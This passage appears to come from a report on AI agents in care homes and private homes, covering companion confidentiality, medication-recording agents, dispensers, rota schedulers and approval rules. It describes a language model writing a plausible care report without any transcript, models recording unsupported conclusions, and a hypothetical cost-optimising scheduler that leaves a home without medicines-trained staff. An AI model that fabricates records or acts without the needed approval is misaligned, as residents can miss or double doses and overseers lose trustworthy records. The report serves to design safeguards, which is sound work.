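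These are good reasons to tell someone who can examine the resident, but weaker reasons to tell her daughter. In a care home, the companion should agree not to contact the daughter, and explain that it has to tell the worker on duty about any fall. The resident should have heard this rule when she first agreed to have the companion, so that she doesn't learn of it only after a fall. The worker can check her for injury, judge whether she has capacity, and record the fall. The worker can also encourage her to tell her daughter, but the resident decides whether to do so.

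If the resident asks the companion to keep this from the staff too, it should refuse openly, because the care provider is responsible for her safety and a secret promise would leave the provider unable to act. This is a loss of privacy, and some residents may prefer to have no companion on those terms. The question is harder in a private home, where there may be no worker to tell. There, the companion should ask her permission to call a nurse or the care provider's on-call line. It should call without permission only if there are signs of immediate danger, such as confused speech after a blow to the head. She can still refuse treatment when help arrives.

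The promise about her daughter gives little protection if the daughter set up the account and can read the transcripts. One woman in Meng and colleagues' study said that her son had configured some of her settings. The provider therefore has to separate the right to manage the device from the right to read the conversations. It also has to decide how the companion responds when the daughter asks whether her mother has fallen. If the companion refused to answer only after a fall, the refusal would reveal the fall, so it should always tell the daughter to ask her mother.

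## Medication-recording agents

A recording agent can cause a resident to miss a dose, even though it never talks to residents or handles tablets and can look like the safest of the three systems to leave running at night. The next carer decides what to give by reading the medication administration record (MAR). If the agent writes "given" at 2 a.m. for a tablet the resident has not taken, a carer who trusts the entry will not give the dose.

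Entries also affect which medicines the home has in stock. NICE, the body that writes health and care guidance for England, tells care home staff to inform the pharmacy when a resident keeps refusing a medicine, so that the pharmacy stops supplying it. If an agent repeatedly recorded "not yet" as a refusal, that medicine could be missing from the trolley a month later.

### From prescription to record

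| Step | What people do | Where an agent can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | A doctor chooses the medicine, dose and times | Copies a change from a letter or phone call into the MAR |
| Dispensing | A pharmacy packs and labels the supply, usually for 28 days | Reorders stock from the record |
| Giving | A carer finds the resident and hands over the tablet | Lists what is due, or releases a dose from a machine |
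| Observing | The carer sees the resident swallow, refuse or spit out the tablet | Infers what happened from speech or sensors |
| Recording | The carer signs the entry | Drafts or completes the entry |

Medication errors can occur before a carer gives the medicine. Barber, Alldred and colleagues (2009), in *Care homes' use of medicines study*, found errors in 8.3% of prescribed medicines and in 9.8% of dispensed items, where the errors were mostly in the labelling. The prescription and the medication administration record (MAR) often disagreed, so an agent could read the MAR correctly and still prompt a carer to give the wrong dose.

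Software has the least information at the observing step. A microphone picks up what people say about a tablet, which may reveal little about where the tablet went. Even a person in the room can be fooled. *Medication administration in aged care facilities*, a systematic review of research going back to 1976, quotes a nurse who describes residents hiding a pill without staff noticing.

### Four facts about one tablet

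A dose can be due, dispensed, swallowed or recorded, and any of these can be true without the others. In the table, "dispensed" means a single dose has left its pack or machine.

| Fact | Evidence for it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Due | The prescription and the clock | Whether anyone went to the trolley |
| Dispensed | A barcode scan, an empty blister or a dispenser's log | Whether the tablet reached the resident's mouth |
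| Swallowed | A carer who watched | Whether the resident hid it |
| Recorded | An entry in the MAR | Whether the entry is true |

The next carer needs to know whether the resident swallowed the tablet. A recording agent has to guess this, because most of the evidence it can collect shows only that the dose was due or dispensed.

A record of "not given" also doesn't show whether a dose was withheld deliberately or missed by mistake. In one study in the review, 58% of missed doses were clinical decisions rather than mistakes. If a nurse holds back a blood pressure tablet because the resident is dizzy, and the agent records only that she didn't give it, a colleague trying to help may give it an hour later. NICE tells staff to record both that a resident did not get a medicine and why. An agent that can't find a reason should ask for one.

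### The two o'clock tablet

In the 60-resident home, the agent has recorded the 2 a.m. dose as given after overhearing talk in the corridor, but the tablet is still in the trolley. Unless the medicines-trained worker remembers the dose, the resident misses it. The day staff who open the medication administration record (MAR) at seven have no reason to check, because the dose is marked as given.

How much a late or missed dose matters depends on the medicine. According to the review, timing is critical for people who take pain medicine or have Parkinson's disease, and delays reduce their quality of life and ability to function. A resident who misses a Parkinson's tablet may be too stiff to get out of bed in the morning, and staff who believe she took it may attribute the stiffness to the disease.

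The agent can also miss a dose that was given. If the worker gives the tablet at two and the resident swallows it, but neither says anything the handset can pick up, the MAR shows the dose as not given and a day carer may give it again.

Carers have tried to repeat doses even where no AI was involved. Szczepura, Wild and Nelson (2011), in *Medication administration errors for older people in long-term residential care*, followed 345 residents in 13 English care homes for three months, using a barcode system that warned staff before they gave a wrong dose. The system flagged 359 attempts to give a medicine on the wrong day. Often one carer had already given that day's dose and a second, who didn't know, was about to repeat it. Some of these carers were agency workers who did not know the resident.

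A second dose of an opioid painkiller can slow a frail person's breathing, and a second dose of the blood thinner warfarin can cause bleeding. One study in the review found that residents who took opioids or warfarin had more adverse drug events, although that doesn't show how many came from double doses. Even paracetamol is a risk if carers repeat it too soon. Attempts to give a four-hourly medicine early made up 45% of the errors the barcode system caught.

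CQC's *Electronic medicines administration records* asks providers whether their system has alerts to stop staff giving medicines too close together. Such an alert measures the time since the last recorded dose, so if the agent fails to record a tablet given at two o'clock, the alert will not warn the carer at seven, even if that is too soon for another dose.

Requiring stronger evidence before the agent writes "given" would prevent some missed doses by reducing false entries, but it would cause more double doses by leaving more gaps in the record. After the corridor conversation, the agent has evidence only that a dose was due and that two workers mentioned it. The MAR should record those two facts and leave open whether the dose was given.

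A carer who doubts an entry in the medication administration record (MAR) can count the tablets left in the resident's pack on the trolley. Suppose the pack should hold 28 tablets before the two o'clock dose. If the MAR shows the dose as given and the pack still holds 28, the resident probably missed it. If the MAR shows it as not given and the pack holds 27, somebody probably gave it, though a worker may have dropped a tablet. Counting cannot detect a tablet that the resident spat out, because the pack still matches the record.

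If counting the remaining medicine doesn't show whether a dose was given, the carer should ring whoever gave the evening medicines, or a health professional, before giving anything that would be dangerous if taken twice. Somebody has to decide in advance who will answer that call at night.

### How often people make mistakes

The agent's errors need comparing with those that carers already make. The best UK figures are old:

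| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barber and colleagues, 2009 | 1,380 chances for error on medicines rounds in 55 homes | 8.4% had an error |
| Szczepura and colleagues, 2011 | 188,249 attempts to give a medicine, checked by barcode | 1.2% triggered a warning |
| *Medication administration in aged care facilities* | Range across several countries and decades | 7.1% to 42% |

The first two are 17 and 15 years old, and many more homes now have electronic records. Three intervention studies in the review found that switching from paper reduced errors significantly, so today's rates may be lower.

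The two UK rates differ so much partly because a barcode system records only attempts to give a medicine, and a carer who forgets a tablet scans nothing. Of the errors that Barber and colleagues observed, 49% were omissions and 22% were wrong doses.

Wrong doses are the medication error that adult social care services most often report to the regulator, according to CQC's *Medicines in health and adult social care*, probably because people notice a wrong dose more easily than a missed one. A home that judged its recording agent by incident reports could therefore miss most of the false "given" entries, since these lead to missed doses.

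Most errors do little harm. Barber and colleagues had experts score the administration errors from 0 (no harm) to 10 (death), and the average was 2.1. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug errors occur in up to 27% of people living in nursing*, a later review of 11 studies found low reported levels of death and permanent disability from medication errors in nursing homes. The review's researchers thought serious harm was probably underreported or undetected.

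A rough calculation favours the agent. Residents in the barcode study each had about 206 doses a month, or about 12,400 a month for a home with 60 residents. At the 2009 error rate, carers would get about 1,000 of these wrong. If a recording agent recorded all 12,400 doses and 1 in 200 entries was false, it would add 62 false entries before anyone checked them.

However, the agent can reduce only errors that come from bad records, such as the repeated doses in the barcode study. Many of the omissions in the 2009 study happened because the medicine wasn't in the home, so accurate records would not have prevented them. Nobody has measured whether the agent prevents more record-related errors than it causes.

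The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires American nursing homes to keep their medication error rate below 5%. The rule concerns how homes handle medicines, so a home could meet it even if its agent made many false entries in the medication administration record (MAR), as long as those entries led to few wrong doses.

### AI notes from real care

Koeszegi (2026) reports the closest test of this technology in elder care. Over 15 months, researchers in Austrian nursing homes worked with 24 care workers and 19 residents to build a system that turns recorded conversations into care documentation. After four mock recordings, they tried it on 40 recordings of real care.

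Every summary contained something useful for the care record, but also inaccurate or irrelevant material. In some errors, the language model drew a conclusion that the conversation didn't support. An error like this can record a dose as given when it was only discussed. The finding groups false statements with harmless irrelevant ones, so it doesn't provide an error rate. The system also wrote general care notes, where a stray sentence does less damage than a wrong word in the medication administration record (MAR).

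In a follow-up study, *From Generic to Personalized*, Kletter and Koeszegi (2026) ran a version of the system in one care home for 22 weeks. Care workers wore the recorder on their clothing, so it captured their voices more clearly than those of residents, who tended to speak softly. The software often confused the two. In eight reports the researchers analysed closely, an average of 27% of the lines contained information about the care worker, and most of these lines mixed it with information about the resident. For example, if a care worker mentioned taking a painkiller for her back, the software could record it in the resident's notes.

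Giving the model a profile of the care worker reduced the share to 18%. But the software built that profile from her recorded conversations, including details about her family and pet, so she loses some privacy.

The language model wrote one report without a transcript. The computer had run out of memory while converting the recording to text, so the model worked from its instructions alone. The report stated that the resident had no complaints, no pain and no change in mood. The care worker gave the report four out of five for quality and judged 90% of it usable.

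This was a single report, and its bland statements may have been true, but it shows a danger that paper charts don't have. A carer who forgets to fill in a paper chart leaves a gap that a colleague can see, whereas a language model that receives no information can fill the gap with something plausible. When its microphone or transcription fails, a recording agent should write nothing and tell the staff that it has stopped recording.

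The two care workers who rated the reports changed little in them. Kletter and Koeszegi suggest that lack of time may be one reason. They also suggest automation bias and self-doubt, because many care workers were writing in a second language and the software's text looked more polished than their own. The study had only 17 rated reports, too few to separate these causes.

Providers have a strong reason to buy such software anyway. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that average documentation time in 14 German care homes fell from about 54 minutes to 39 after staff got an AI speech assistant. Staff spent less time writing and slightly more reviewing entries and looking things up. The first author works for voize, which makes such software, and the study compared the homes only with their own earlier performance.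 If the saving is real, a home could use some of the time for checking.

### Who may sign a record

English guidance assumes that a human signs the medicines record. CQC's *Medicines administration records in adult social care* states that care home staff or care workers should sign each record, whether paper or electronic, and complete each entry as soon as possible after the person receiving care has taken the medicine. They must also record refusals. In home care, the record should show who gave the medicine and whether the person took or declined it.

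NICE is stricter about the order of events. Staff must record a medicine only after the resident has taken it, and finish with one resident before moving on to the next. NICE adds that mistakes are less likely when one member of staff does the recording instead of two, probably because with two, the person who writes the record may not be the person who saw the resident. A recording agent creates the same problem.

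Under these rules an agent can draft an entry but can't complete one. The worker who approves 180 entries at 2 a.m. meets the signature requirement, but she signs hours late for tablets she didn't see anyone take. A provider that relies on her approval would have trouble showing that it follows the guidance.

For controlled drugs, such as morphine, NICE also asks that the worker who gives the drug and a trained witness both sign a separate register. The worker should sign the MAR as well. An audio recording might help an investigator afterwards, but it would not meet the recommendation for a witness's signature. Whatever software it uses, a home with only one medicines-trained worker at night therefore has to train a colleague as a witness or bring someone in.

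A home may depart from NICE's recommendations for good reason because they are guidance. But CQC links accurate medicines records to regulations 12 and 17, which are law. Most of the detail in the guidance and regulations predates AI agents, and a regulator could one day accept a sensor's entry for a low-risk medicine. For now, a home that lets an agent sign medicines records has little basis for defending that decision.

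### Drafts, scans and unverified entries

The simplest safeguard is to keep the agent's entry as a draft until the carer who gave the medicine confirms it. A hospital system described in *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* works roughly this way. Nurses speak into a phone, the software sorts their words into a structured note, and nothing reaches the hospital's records until the nurse reviews the note and triggers the upload.

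The Austrian care workers' light editing suggests that a review screen alone is weak protection. Kletter and Koeszegi propose occasionally asking questions that make the care worker recall what happened. For a medicine, the screen could ask "Did you see her swallow it?" and leave the answer blank. The care worker then has to supply a fact the agent lacks, which is harder to do without thinking than approving a finished sentence. If the screen asked 60 times a night, though, care workers would start answering automatically.

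A second safeguard checks the agent's draft entry against evidence the agent didn't produce, such as a barcode scan. In the barcode study, the carer scanned the resident's code and then the medicine's, and the system checked the resident, medicine, time, dose, quantity and expiry date. The corridor entry would fail this check because nobody scanned anything at two o'clock.

Staff took the barcode warnings seriously. In three months, the system flagged 2,289 potential errors, and staff went ahead despite an alert only 142 times. The warning came while the carer was holding the tablet and could still act on it, which is not the case when a false entry sits in a queue. All 13 homes were rated good or better, so other homes might do worse.

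But carers scanned each medicine before giving it, so a scan is evidence only that the medicine was dispensed. The system also had no scanning data for 12% of doses. At that rate, about 22 of the 180 drafts in the night-time example would have no scan to match. Some of those drafts would be false and many would be true, and the agent could not tell them apart.

Those 22 need their own status. The barcode system already had a similar one, "missing record", which it entered when the time window for a dose passed without a scan. A recording agent could mark a doubtful entry as "unverified" and show the next carer the evidence, for example "Staff mentioned the 2 a.m. tablet, but there is no scan and nobody has confirmed it."

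When a dose is marked "unverified", software that warns against double doses should assume that the resident may have taken it, while software that flags missed doses should assume that she may not have. The entry must never change to "given" just because time has passed. Someone should resolve unverified entries before the next dose is due, starting with the medicines that are most dangerous to miss or repeat. If half the entries are unverified every morning, staff will stop checking them, so the home should fix its scanning or switch the agent off.

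### A list the agent cannot change

Another safeguard is to limit what the software can change. *AI-Care* (Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant from the University of California, Davis, for people with Alzheimer's disease or related dementias. It manages calendars and to-do lists and answers questions about medicines and allergies, but it does not make treatment decisions or keep a MAR.

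The assistant stores information separately according to how much harm a mistake could do. The person's caregiver controls the records of allergies and medicines, which the assistant can only read. The assistant can change a separate set of records containing appointments, to-do items and unfinished requests. If it mishears a sentence, it might move a hairdresser's appointment by mistake, but it can't delete a penicillin allergy.

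Requests then pass through three safety layers:

1. Before planning anything, the system checks the request for allergy conflicts, breaches of medication policy, missing permissions and subjects outside its scope.
2. While collecting the details, it checks each one separately and can reject it. For example, it can block a to-do item that conflicts with a known allergy even if the request seemed safe.
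3. Immediately before changing any data, it checks the complete action against its rules and the user's permissions.

If details are missing, the assistant asks for them instead of guessing. It also logs every change and every request it refuses for safety reasons, so the caregiver can review them.

The three layers could fail together. If a daughter forgets to add a new allergy, a conflict with it could pass all of them. The evidence is also limited. In the pilot, four women with mild to moderate impairment and an average age of 84 created a to-do item, added a calendar entry and checked their allergy list. They rated the assistant as trustworthy and competent, but the pilot didn't test whether the layers would stop a dangerous request.

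A care home could apply the same separation to its MAR. The agent would read the prescribed medicines, doses and allergies but write only to a drafts area, and each draft would enter the record only when a carer signed it. If the agent overheard "she's coming off the warfarin", it could draft a note for a nurse but could not remove warfarin from the list. Changes to the list might require two trained workers, since NICE already recommends that a second trained person check and sign any new handwritten MAR.

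This protects the record of what a resident has been prescribed, but it does little to confirm that she took a particular dose, such as a tablet due at two o'clock at night, because the record lists only what she should take.

### Dispensers in private homes

In a private home at night, there may be no carer to confirm what medication was taken. Some people use an automated dispenser, which holds their tablets in locked compartments and releases each dose at a set time. If nobody removes the dose, the device can alert a relative or a remote monitoring centre.

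Suppose a woman's tablets are due at 10 p.m. The dispenser sounds an alarm and unlocks them. At 11 p.m. they are still there, so the dispenser alerts the monitoring centre, and an operator rings her. The operator knows only that the tablets haven't moved. The woman may be asleep in her chair, staying with her son, or lying on the bathroom floor. If she doesn't answer, someone has to go to her home to check.

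The lack of an alert doesn't prove that a resident took her medication. If she removes the tablets from the dispenser and leaves them on the arm of her chair, the dispenser still logs a successful release. The agent should therefore record "removed at 10:04 p.m.", never "taken", and the next carer to visit should check for tablets left out.

A late dose can also be dangerous if it is taken too close to the next one. This could happen if the operator doesn't reach the patient until 3 a.m. and her next tablets are due at 6 a.m. A pharmacist should set a cut-off for each medicine in advance, after which the dispenser locks the missed dose away. The operator then doesn't have to make a clinical decision over the phone.

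Informal caregivers in private homes have a worse record with medication than paid carers. In *Enhancing safe medication use in home care*, relatives and other informal caregivers reported an average of 13.5 medication errors each over the previous year, most of them in dosage. The number varied widely, with 42% reporting none, and people forget or never notice some of their mistakes. A dispenser should prevent many errors of dose and timing if it is filled correctly, but if someone fills it wrongly, it will release the wrong tablets on schedule until the next refill.

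The Care Quality Commission (CQC) does not require providers to record individual doses when people manage their own medicines, so a medicine dispenser's log may be the only record of what happened overnight. But CQC counts reminding someone to take a medicine as medicines support, which homecare workers must record each time. Its list of what counts as support doesn't mention reminders from machines. A provider that installs a dispenser should therefore state in the care plan whether the person or the provider is managing the medicines, and who reads the log.

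## Scheduling systems and harm without contact

A scheduling system determines who comes to a resident, when, and with what training, so it can harm her without speaking to her or handling her tablets. A mistake can leave her without insulin, with a carer who doesn't notice that she is ill, or in a building where nobody on shift can give medicines.

### How a rota hurts people

Missed visits can cause harm slowly. A diabetic man in his seventies in New Zealand injected his own insulin, and nurses checked on this when they came for his catheter care. *Human error saw man miss catheter care for four months* (1News, 2024) reports that after an error in its discharge process, the nursing organisation Nurse Maude stopped scheduling the catheter visits, and the insulin checks ended with them. He reached hospital with a urinary infection and life-threatening complications of high blood sugar (RNZ,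 2024). Nurse Maude blamed human error, but software that dropped the catheter visits would also have ended the insulin checks without anyone noticing.

A carer can also turn up and miss the problem. *Rose Hollingworth* (Stevens, 2024), a coroner's report, describes a carer who found Hollingworth, a frail 83-year-old Londoner, apparently asleep, rang the office, and left without checking her. Later that day the carer found her unresponsive. Hollingworth had an unsurvivable brain bleed, so an earlier check would not have saved her. But the coroner found that the carer should have been concerned, because Hollingworth was normally up and waiting.

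A carer who knows a person's routine is more likely to notice such a change. Sweden requires home care services to offer each user a fixed care contact unless this is clearly unnecessary (Socialstyrelsen, *Fast omsorgskontakt i hemtjänsten*, 2023). In a 2025 follow-up, Socialstyrelsen, the national welfare board, found that three in four older users had received the offer.

A shift can have enough staff but nobody with a particular skill. Louise Walker, who was 89 and had dementia, fell in her room at a Florida assisted living community on a night when the medication technician had gone home early. The Washington Post's *Assisted living managers say an algorithm prevented hiring enough staff* (2024) reports that a caregiver on her fourth 12-hour night shift of the week had to handle the emergency. She texted her boss, searched for paperwork, and called a non-emergency ambulance service 40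 minutes after finding Walker. Walker died four days later. The company denies wrongdoing, and the family's medical expert could not say that a faster response would necessarily have saved her.

### What a scheduler optimises

A scheduler searches for the rota with the best score on its objective, often the lowest cost, among those that satisfy its constraints. A hard constraint rules a rota out. A soft constraint only adds a penalty, so the software will break it whenever the saving is larger. A home care agency might use this score, where lower is better:

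score = wages + travel + penalty × visits by unfamiliar carers

If the penalty for sending a stranger is £2 and the familiar carer costs £3 more in travel, the scheduler will send the stranger every time. These figures and those in the next example are illustrative.

A need that appears in neither a scheduling system's objective nor its constraints has no effect on the rota. *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine* (Park and Newbold, 2026) describes a hypothetical scheduler told to cut evening labour cost while keeping recorded indicators within range. It could do both and still harm patients whose decline would not show up in those indicators in time.

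Suppose an agency makes 40 evening visits of 30 minutes each, and its scheduling system cuts them to 25. That saves 200 minutes, or £50 an evening at £15 an hour. Every visit still happens on time, so the agency's figures for missed and late visits don't change. But a carer may have used those five minutes to check the fridge and notice that the client hadn't eaten supper.

Some real tools already have a similar objective. Park and Newbold cite a study of a large emergency department where new staffing software mainly lowered the hourly cost of nursing, with no measurable harm to patient flow. They call the study careful and don't suggest that it hurt anyone. A person still approved the staffing, and Park and Newbold are concerned about what the same objective would do without that person.

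The law sets fewer constraints than a family might expect. US nursing homes no longer have a federal staffing minimum, and the Post found in 2024 that only 13 states set one for assisted living. Where the law sets no minimum, the care provider has to choose one and enter it, because the software applies only the rules it is given.

### Park and Newbold's three propositions

Park and Newbold's paper is an invited editorial in a nursing management journal. Their three propositions are hypotheses about a risk that nobody has yet observed in nursing at scale, and for each they name a result that would disprove it.

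| Proposition | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Failure spread: errors may become correlated across patients when systems act without review at each step | Harm in units using such systems is as scattered across patients and shifts as in similar units without them |
| Coordination: automation may remove recorded tasks and also weaken the unrecorded work of noticing and passing things on | Measured workload falls, while missed care, failure to rescue and speed of escalation stay stable or improve |
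| Measurement: the same staffing ratio may come to stand for different work | The link between staffing and patient outcomes is the same in units with high and low AI use |

The first proposition starts from the fact that a staffing ratio limits how many people one nurse's mistake can harm. With one nurse to four patients, a tired nurse's mistake reaches four people at most, and a colleague may catch it. When one system serves the whole building, a single failure could harm everyone in it at once, even if the system is more reliable than any nurse.

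A coordinator who rings round to fill a shift may also learn that one worker is exhausted and that a resident has been unsettled all evening. Software can fill the shift without those conversations, and the time saved will look like pure gain even though such information may be missed. As support, Park and Newbold cite a study of more than 1,600 runs of multi-agent AI systems, in which about 37% of failures came from misalignment between agents, such as handovers that lost information. The study covers software working with software, so it supports the claim about nurses only by analogy.

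The third proposition concerns what managers can learn from their own staffing figures. Employers usually record AI as a technology purchase, so few staffing datasets show which tasks a machine has taken over. Staffing ratios could be misleading even before AI. Across 122 UK acute hospitals, 81.9% of wards met the recommended daytime ratio, yet patients needed 35,698 hours of direct nursing and the hospitals together fell 4,128 hours short.

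Park and Newbold think the strongest objection comes from the nursing researcher Linda Aiken. In a 2018 interview, Aiken could not name a technology that had saved nurses time, and said that every one had required more nursing work. If AI agents follow that pattern, they will need supervision, paperwork will grow, and ratios will keep working for another 20 years. Park and Newbold reply that agents, unlike earlier technologies, can act without a person operating them, but accept that they could be wrong. The German care homes with an AI speech assistant may be an early exception to Aiken's pattern, if their time savings are real.

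They also concede that their argument doesn't apply to most clinical AI, which is narrow and supervised. The argument therefore doesn't cover a scheduler that only drafts a rota for the manager, but it does cover one that moves workers at 2 a.m. without anyone's approval.

### Sixty separate slips or one shared fault

A correlated failure can be worse than separate slips even when the average risk is the same. Suppose a home has 60 residents, each with a 1% chance of harm on any night. That risk could come from separate slips, or from a single fault that harms all 60 at once on one night in a hundred.

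| | Separate slips | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average harms a night | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Nights with no harm | about 55% | 99% |
| Nights with one or two harms | about 43% | none |
| Nights with five or more harms | about 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 100, with all 60 harmed |

Two night workers can usually cope with one or two residents in trouble, but not with 60.

A shared fault is also harder to find in a trial. Over 30 nights, separate slips would cause 18 harms on average, while the system with the shared fault would have a 74% chance of causing none. A care provider comparing the two would probably conclude that the system was far safer. The provider would need a trial of about 300 nights to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

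Scheduling faults seldom endanger all residents equally. A rota with no medicines-trained worker, for example, mainly endangers the residents who need medicines that night. A fault that affects many residents may also be easier to notice once it happens, and a single correction can protect them all.

Unlike most slips at the bedside, a rota mistake can affect every resident in a home, even without software. If the manager forgets to put a medicines-trained worker on the night shift, all the residents go without one. A shared scheduler can spread a mistake across many homes. Twenty managers in 20 homes are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same night, but if all 20 homes rely on one scheduler and each has 60 residents, one bad update could affect 1,200 people. Park and Newbold's first proposition is therefore more convincing for a chain than for a single home.

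### Brookdale's staffing algorithm

The community where Walker fell belonged to Brookdale Senior Living, the largest senior living operator in the US. Brookdale used a program called Service Alignment, which came from a company it had taken over. Executives at that company had timed caregivers with stopwatches as they made beds or changed residents. The program used those times and each resident's assessed needs to calculate how many minutes of care a building required, and therefore how many workers it needed.

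Service Alignment is a formula that sets staffing levels, not an AI agent that moves workers around overnight. But it shows how a number calculated away from residents can affect their care. The Post based its reporting on court records, internal documents and interviews with more than 35 current and former employees. Near Fort Worth, residents often could not undress, shower and dress again in the 20 minutes allowed. In New Port Richey, Florida, the algorithm recommended fewer caregivers than there were buildings.

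The company's budget also affected staffing. When Brookdale introduced the program everywhere in 2013, its chief executive said a main goal was to avoid overstaffing. A senior director later wrote that no community would get more than two additional full-time employees, whatever the algorithm recommended. She told the Post she had meant to help local managers interpret the new figures and adjust them to residents' needs.

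Former employees said that managers who scheduled more workers than the algorithm advised had to propose a plan of correction, and that those who did so repeatedly could lose part of their bonus. Patricia McNeal, who managed Walker's community, brought in extra workers as "training" staff without approval. Brookdale fired her a few weeks before Walker died. If these accounts are right, the managers had the epistemic access that oversight requires but very little causal power. Objections sometimes worked. A Chicago community with tiny lifts got its old staffing level back after Brookdale sent someone to time the journeys to dinner.

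Brookdale called the account of penalties inaccurate and disputed McNeal's story. In a statement quoted in Senior Housing News' *New Washington Post Investigation Centers on Brookdale Senior Living Staffing Algorithm* (2024), the company said the tool guides local leaders, who have discretion to adjust staffing, and sets no maximum. A 2023 ruling in a California lawsuit gives this some support. A federal judge refused to let some claims proceed as a class action, partly because the residents had not shown that Brookdale's communities were similarly staffed.

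The staffing numbers are also in dispute. An expert for residents in another lawsuit found that seven North Carolina communities each fell below the state's care staffing minimum in at least 10% of shifts between 2016 and 2022. Brookdale's expert replied that the count left out people such as cooks who helped with care when they had time.

Both main disputes have since ended in settlements. A shareholder had accused Brookdale's leaders of breaching their duties by relying on the algorithm, which she said led to chronic understaffing. Bonvissuto (2025), in *Brookdale to implement reforms, pay $1.9 million in attorney’s fees*, reports that a judge approved governance reforms and the legal fees in July 2025. Brookdale's *Summary Notice of Proposed Derivative Settlement* (2025) states that the defendants admitted no fault. The California case ended in October 2025, mostly with improvements to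 disability access. According to RBGG, a law firm for the residents, Brookdale must also describe staffing more clearly at two communities and report on it to the residents' lawyers for two years.

Neither settlement established whether the algorithm had harmed anyone. Understaffing can be dangerous whatever its cause. In a 2026 case that involved no algorithm, *AG Campbell Secures $2.75 Million Settlement With Nursing Home Ownership Group*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, lists pressure ulcers, medication errors, dehydration and broken bones among the alleged results of understaffing.

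### Do schedulers need care-grade oversight?

Min and Min exclude rostering, billing and supply systems from their safety framework for AI in long-term care. They argue that such software produces no information about individual residents and does not inform decisions about their care. The exclusion keeps the framework focused on signals such as fall alerts, and it is reasonable for software that prints next month's rota.

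Park and Newbold see a gap in safety regulation. Scheduling software is changing nursing work, but it is usually not regulated as a medical device and so falls outside the safety rules for those devices. EU law may class some software that allocates tasks to workers as high-risk, but the classification depends on how the software treats those workers.

Park and Newbold have the better case on schedulers that act by themselves. Min and Min's framework covers systems whose actions may influence residents' care or safety, and sending away the only worker who can give medicines is such an action. The framework also depends on having enough staff to check and respond to alerts. A scheduler can remove those staff, so a home could follow the framework and still lose a worker the home relies on.

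Overseeing every rota change as strictly as direct care would be excessive. If a manager had to approve each swap between two equally qualified workers who both know the residents, she would get many calls at night and might start approving swaps without thinking. The stricter oversight should apply when a change could leave residents without a visit, a familiar carer or someone with the necessary skills.

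A care provider cannot pass this responsibility to the software company by buying its product. The English ombudsman took a similar view of contracted care when it held Greenwich Council responsible for a home care company's missed visits and medication errors, as CASCAIDr's *Greenwich Council’s safeguarding and complaint handling failures called out* (2026) reports.

### The worker sent across town

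In the invented example, the scheduler's only rule was to have two workers in each home. It followed that rule and left the first home with nobody who could give medicines.

A hard skill constraint would have blocked the swap. For each home, at every minute of the night:

- workers in the building ≥ 2
- workers in the building with a current medicines certificate ≥ 1

The minimum staffing rule has to apply at every minute because a worker travelling between two homes covers neither. If she leaves 30 minutes before her replacement arrives, one person is alone with 60 residents for that half hour, even though the rota shows two. No worker should leave until her replacement is in the building.

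The scheduler's next step depends on who is ill. If the second home still has a medicines-trained worker, the scheduler can send the relief worker there directly. The journey is longer, but both homes keep someone who can give medicines. If the sick worker was the only one at the second home who could do so, no available rota satisfies the rules, and the scheduler should leave the first home's staff where they are and call a person. Park and Newbold recommend this principle from Toyota's factories, where a machine stopped itself and called a worker when something went wrong.

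Restrictions on who may visit a resident should also be hard constraints, because people forget them or never learn them. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Southampton City Council (18 013 709)*, the out-of-hours team covering an evening visit had a new coordinator on duty and did not know that one care worker was barred from the client's home. Software would have enforced the ban, but only if someone had entered it.

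A cap on automatic changes limits the damage from faults that the constraints miss. The provider could allow the scheduler one reassignment per home per night without approval. The swap in the example moved one worker out of the first home and another in, so it would have exceeded the cap even without a skill rule. But a cap takes effect on the nights when automatic help is most useful, such as when snow keeps six workers from getting to work. After reaching the cap, the scheduler should keep drafting changes and present them as one plan, so that the manager can judge the whole night at once.

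An alarm for uncovered visits has to compare the care given with the care plan rather than the schedule. Nurse Maude had scheduled no more catheter visits, so an alarm based on the schedule would not have gone off for four months. Every resident's record should state the longest safe gap between visits and the skills the resident needs on site overnight. The alarm in the home would then go off at 2 a.m. because a resident is due a tablet and nobody in the building can give it.

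The alarm should not count a visit as covered just because a carer arrived. Hollingworth's carer came in the morning and left without checking her. New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner criticised another care company, Access Community Health, for having no adequate process for clients who don't answer the door, and recommended flagging the files of people who need safety checks. A visit could stay open until the carer confirms that she saw the resident awake and gave the planned care.

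If the scheduler fails, staff need a copy of the plan that it cannot alter. Under Göteborgs Stad's *Rutin för att säkerställa planering och utförande av hemtjänst vid driftstopp*, home care units in Gothenburg print the planned visits when they lock the schedule the day before, and again after any changes on the day. With the printout, workers can keep visiting and notice names that have disappeared from the screen, though they can't tell from it whether the plan was right.

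The provider should name who approves the scheduler's objective and who approves its exceptions at night. The night approver should not be someone whose bonus shrinks when they pay for an extra worker. Park and Newbold suggest a register of what each system optimises, who approved that objective, and which tasks the system has taken over.

When the scheduler rings the manager, it should tell her how the change would affect the first home: "If she goes, nobody at the first home can give medicines until seven." The manager can then refuse the swap and look for a medicines-trained agency worker for the second home. If the manager doesn't answer, the medicines-trained worker stays at the first home and the scheduler calls the next person on the list, because the second home is still a worker short.

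## Which actions need approval, and how systems are stopped

A care provider has to decide in advance what each system may do alone, what needs a person's agreement, and what happens when that person doesn't reply. The last decision depends on the risk of doing nothing. If a manager doesn't answer a scheduling system's call about moving a medicines-trained worker, the worker stays where she is, because leaving the rota unchanged is safer than changing it without approval. But doing nothing is dangerous when a resident is heading for the front door.

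### Permissions for nine actions

Three questions settle most cases. Can someone undo the action? How bad is the worst result? How soon must someone decide?

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends that organisations using AI agents require human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, behaviour outside an agent's normal pattern, and anything users choose to reserve for themselves. None of these criteria concerns urgency. The framework also suggests that systems deny an action by default when supervisors are unreachable. Denial is the right default for an extra dose of medicine but not for a call for help, so each action needs its own default.

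The table lists proposed permissions for the example home and for private homes. "Asks" means the software needs approval before it acts. "Acts" means a person monitors the software and can intervene, and staff are told each time it acts. "Barred" means the software has no way to take the action, though a person still can. For the two rota actions, the last three columns show where the person in charge of the rota is.

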